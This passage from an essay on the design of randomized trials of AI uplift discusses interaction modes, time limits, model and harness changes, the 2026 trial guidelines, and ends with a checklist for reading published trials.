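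Participants can also switch modes without permission. Researchers usually worry that the comparison group will secretly use AI. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest lending participants restricted laptops, blocking websites, and letting participants admit violations afterwards without penalty. A trial that compares modes needs the same precautions within its AI groups. If a fifth of the chat group used an agent at home, the group's success rate would rise from 20% to 23%, and the measured gap between chat and the steered agent would shrink from 15 points to 12.

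### Time limits

A time limit can favour one mode over another as much as the choice of task does. Suppose one run of the agent takes six hours but needs only one hour of the person's attention. The person can finish one run within a limit of eight clock hours, but could supervise eight runs within a limit of eight hours of active human time, one after another or several at once. Active time is the better limit for measuring how much effort AI saves people, while clock time matters more when, for example, a defender must respond to an attack by tomorrow.

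Recording both takes little effort when software logs people's activity. The guidelines recommend logging active and idle time to check whether one group tried harder than the other, but in autonomous mode, an idle keyboard may mean that the person delegated the task well rather than gave up.

### Changing models and harnesses

A trial that compares a new model with an old one, like METR's fixed-task pilot, doesn't measure uplift over working without AI and may also need many more people. If chat users had a success rate of 18% with the old model and 20% with the new one, both models would roughly double the unaided rate, but detecting the difference between them would take about 6,000 people per group.

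*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows the problem in a safety decision. Reflection, Beam's developer, compared an early version of Beam with the existing model Kimi K3 by testing how well people without scientific training could plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using each. After noting the small sample and a significant outlier, the report concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. A comparison between two models can't establish that by itself. If the plans in both groups were very poor, that would be some evidence of no material uplift, but only for the planning stage.

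Every group should use the same harness unless the trial is testing the harness. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested one part of the harness, the standing instructions. Its three agents shared a model and an interface and differed only in those instructions, so differences between the groups can't be due to a better model. A trial of modes could likewise give every group the same model and tools but different rules about who acts.

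Products also change during long trials. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed that a model had started refusing more requests even though its name hadn't changed. Freezing the model and harness keeps the treatment constant, but it requires the developer's cooperation, and the results may be out of date by the time they appear. If updates continue and reach everyone at the same time, the randomisation is still valid, but the trial measures the effect of access to a changing product. If an update halfway through raised success with the steered agent from 35% to 45%, the trial's estimate would be about 40%, which is wrong for both versions.

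A sensible compromise is to freeze the model version that participants use and rerun the model-alone baseline after each major update. The reruns don't measure how people would do with the new version, but a large jump in the baseline would be a sign that the trial may understate current uplift.

### What the 2026 guidelines say about mode

Two papers from 2026 give the most detailed advice on running these trials. One of them, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, recommends that researchers choose the estimand and one main outcome in advance, publish the plan, and measure participants' AI skills before randomising. The main analysis should estimate the effect of being offered the AI, with the effect of using it estimated as a check. Researchers should also fix the model version and make the groups' interfaces identical except for the AI. These guidelines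 fill a gap left by STREAM, which covers only benchmark tests.

None of the 33 guidelines covers which interaction mode to test or how to choose one. The paper criticises earlier standards for not covering the AI's degree of autonomy, but its own guidelines don't cover it either. It comes closest in a list of threats to validity, where it warns that a study's "access modality" may differ from the one people use in practice. One guideline suggests counting people as compliant if they use the AI on more than 80% of tasks. Someone who pastes questions into a chat window and someone who supervises five agents could both meet that threshold.

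Two of the recommendations are also awkward for trials of agents. The first is to give both groups identical interfaces. This is easy for chat, since the comparison group can use the same screen with the chat box switched off, but there is no obvious equivalent for an agent that works alone for hours. The second is to avoid combining AI with extra training, because the trial then can't separate their effects. Researchers can solve this by training everyone before randomising, or they can state that they are testing AI plus training. The guidelines are untested, and according to the paper, more autonomous systems may change how people work with AI in ways that cannot be anticipated.

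Paskov and colleagues report practitioners' recommendations, including shared task libraries, clearer conventions for comparison groups, stable model versions and ways to handle differences in AI skill. They also suggest using AI agents as pilot participants to find badly designed tasks cheaply, and studying products that companies release to some users before others. A staggered release of an agent to people who already have chat would be a good way to compare modes. But the paper mentions interaction modes only in passing, in a remark that measuring AI skill helps match a study to the modes it is meant to capture.

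Both papers would be more useful here if they added a rule that the description of the treatment should include the mode, and that the conclusion should apply only to that mode. For example, "access to Claude" would become "eight hours of active time steering Claude Code, after a day's training".

### A checklist for reading a published trial

- Which mode did people use, and did the researchers assign it or let people choose?
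- Does the main result describe everyone offered AI or only those who used it?
- What could the comparison group use: nothing, the internet, or an older model?
- If the trial found no significant effect, does the interval exclude an effect large enough to worry about?
- How did the model do alone, with the same materials, time and grading?
- How much practice had people had with that mode before the trial began?
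- Does the outcome cover the whole job, or only the part done on a computer?
- Do the reported hours mean clock time or active human time?
- Which model version and harness did people have, and did either change during the trial?
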